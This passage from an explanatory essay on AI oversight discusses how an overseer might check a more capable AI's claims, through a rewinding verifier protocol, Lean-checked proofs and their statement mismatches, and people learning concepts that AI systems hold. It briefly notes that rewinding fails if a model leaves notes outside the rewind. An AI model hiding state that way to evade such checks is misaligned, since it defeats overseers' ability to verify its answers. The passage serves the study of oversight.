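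Guan and colleagues' verifier questions a single prover, which it can rewind, and needs no honest debater. Whoever controls the computer an AI model runs on can rewind it by saving its state, asking a question, restoring the saved state and asking a different question. The model cannot make its second answer fit its first, because after the rewind it has no trace of the first question. This protection fails if the model can leave notes somewhere the rewind does not reach.

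The claim must concern the result of a computation, which may consult an "oracle" many times. The oracle could be a database or a person's judgement. The computation must also be robust, meaning that its result would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers changed. The protocol then works as follows:

1. The prover commits itself to a complete record of the computation, including the oracle's answer to every question.
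2. The verifier reads a few places in the record to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. An error-correcting code makes this possible, because it ensures that any two different records differ in many places.
3. The verifier picks t of the recorded answers at random and puts the same questions to the real oracle.

If the claimed result is false but follows from the recorded answers, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong. A verifier that checks t questions at random misses every wrong answer with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 0.3 and t = 80, this is less than one in a trillion.

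Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with handwritten digits. The computation ran a classifier on as many as 67 million random views of an image, each showing six pixels, and reported whether most of the answers favoured a particular digit. The verifier typically needed between 74 and 80 of those answers, whatever the computation's size. At the largest size it took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The researchers selected 50 images for which the computation was robust. They point out that, for a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about as many views and done without a prover. The protocol is needed when the computation does something more complicated with the answers.

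If the oracle is a person, eighty judgements could confirm a result that depends on millions, and nobody would have to understand how the millions fit together. The method might therefore work for a property too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole, so long as the property is built from judgements that people can make. The overseer would still have to know which computation yields K. If no combination of human judgements determines K, she would also need a different oracle, such as a measuring instrument.

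### Proofs that a computer checks

For some claims, a computer can check the entire proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check step by step, so a reader who trusts the program need not follow the argument. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof.

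The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Lean would catch a wrong sign in the middle of an argument. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results appeared without full verification.

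Lean checks the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one they had in mind. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) makes this point about ten results that OpenAI published in August with Lean proofs. A person has to read each formal statement and decide whether it expresses the intended conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company's staff helped put those proofs into Lean and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

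Such mismatches can be easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose an engineer uses natural numbers to state that a beam's strength minus its load is never negative. Lean will accept a proof of this for every beam, including beams that would collapse. The proof is valid, but the statement does not express what the engineer meant.

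Formal proof might help even with a property no human could grasp, provided the system could write down a definition of it. Suppose the system produces a ten-thousand-page definition of K and a proof that design 12 satisfies it. Lean could check the proof. The overseer could also have a computer apply the definition to the original designs to see whether it divides them the same way. But a definition of J might pass that test too, and she could not tell the two definitions apart by reading them.

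A different theorem might help her more. The system could try to prove that every design satisfying its definition also has a property she understands, such as staying below 80 degrees according to an agreed model of heat. She would have to understand the temperature claim and the model, but not the ten thousand pages. If Lean accepted the proof, she could rely on the temperature claim as far as the model was accurate, whether or not the definition captured K.

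### Learning the property

The overseer could also try to learn to recognise K. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports in full the chess research that Kim described. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and found chess positions that exemplify them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge beyond what people had, but that people can learn it.

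The study included only four players, all among the best in the world. The choice of concepts also favoured a good result, because the team had discarded the 96 per cent of candidates that failed its test with a second AI agent. The study is good evidence that people can learn some concepts that an AI system developed without them, but it gives little evidence about whether they could learn the discarded ones.

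Similarly, the overseer might study 60 of the original designs with their groups marked, and then try to sort another 40. If she got 32 right, the chance of doing that well by guessing would be less than one in ten thousand. She could then label new designs with about 80 per cent accuracy. If her errors were independent, she would need about 2.8 times as many labels as someone with perfect judgement.

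But if J and K coincide on all 100 designs, she might have learned to recognise J instead. A grandmaster has some protection against this kind of mistake, because he can try a new idea in his games and see whether he wins more. The overseer can build machines from her designs, but this will help her only if K has effects she can measure.

If even one engineer learned to recognise K, that engineer could do for the overseer what the buyer's neighbours do for him, and could also judge the work of graders and detectors. But teaching can succeed only if people are able to learn to recognise K. If K is beyond human minds, no set of examples will be enough, and the overseer could not tell from repeated failure whether K was unlearnable or she had chosen the wrong examples.
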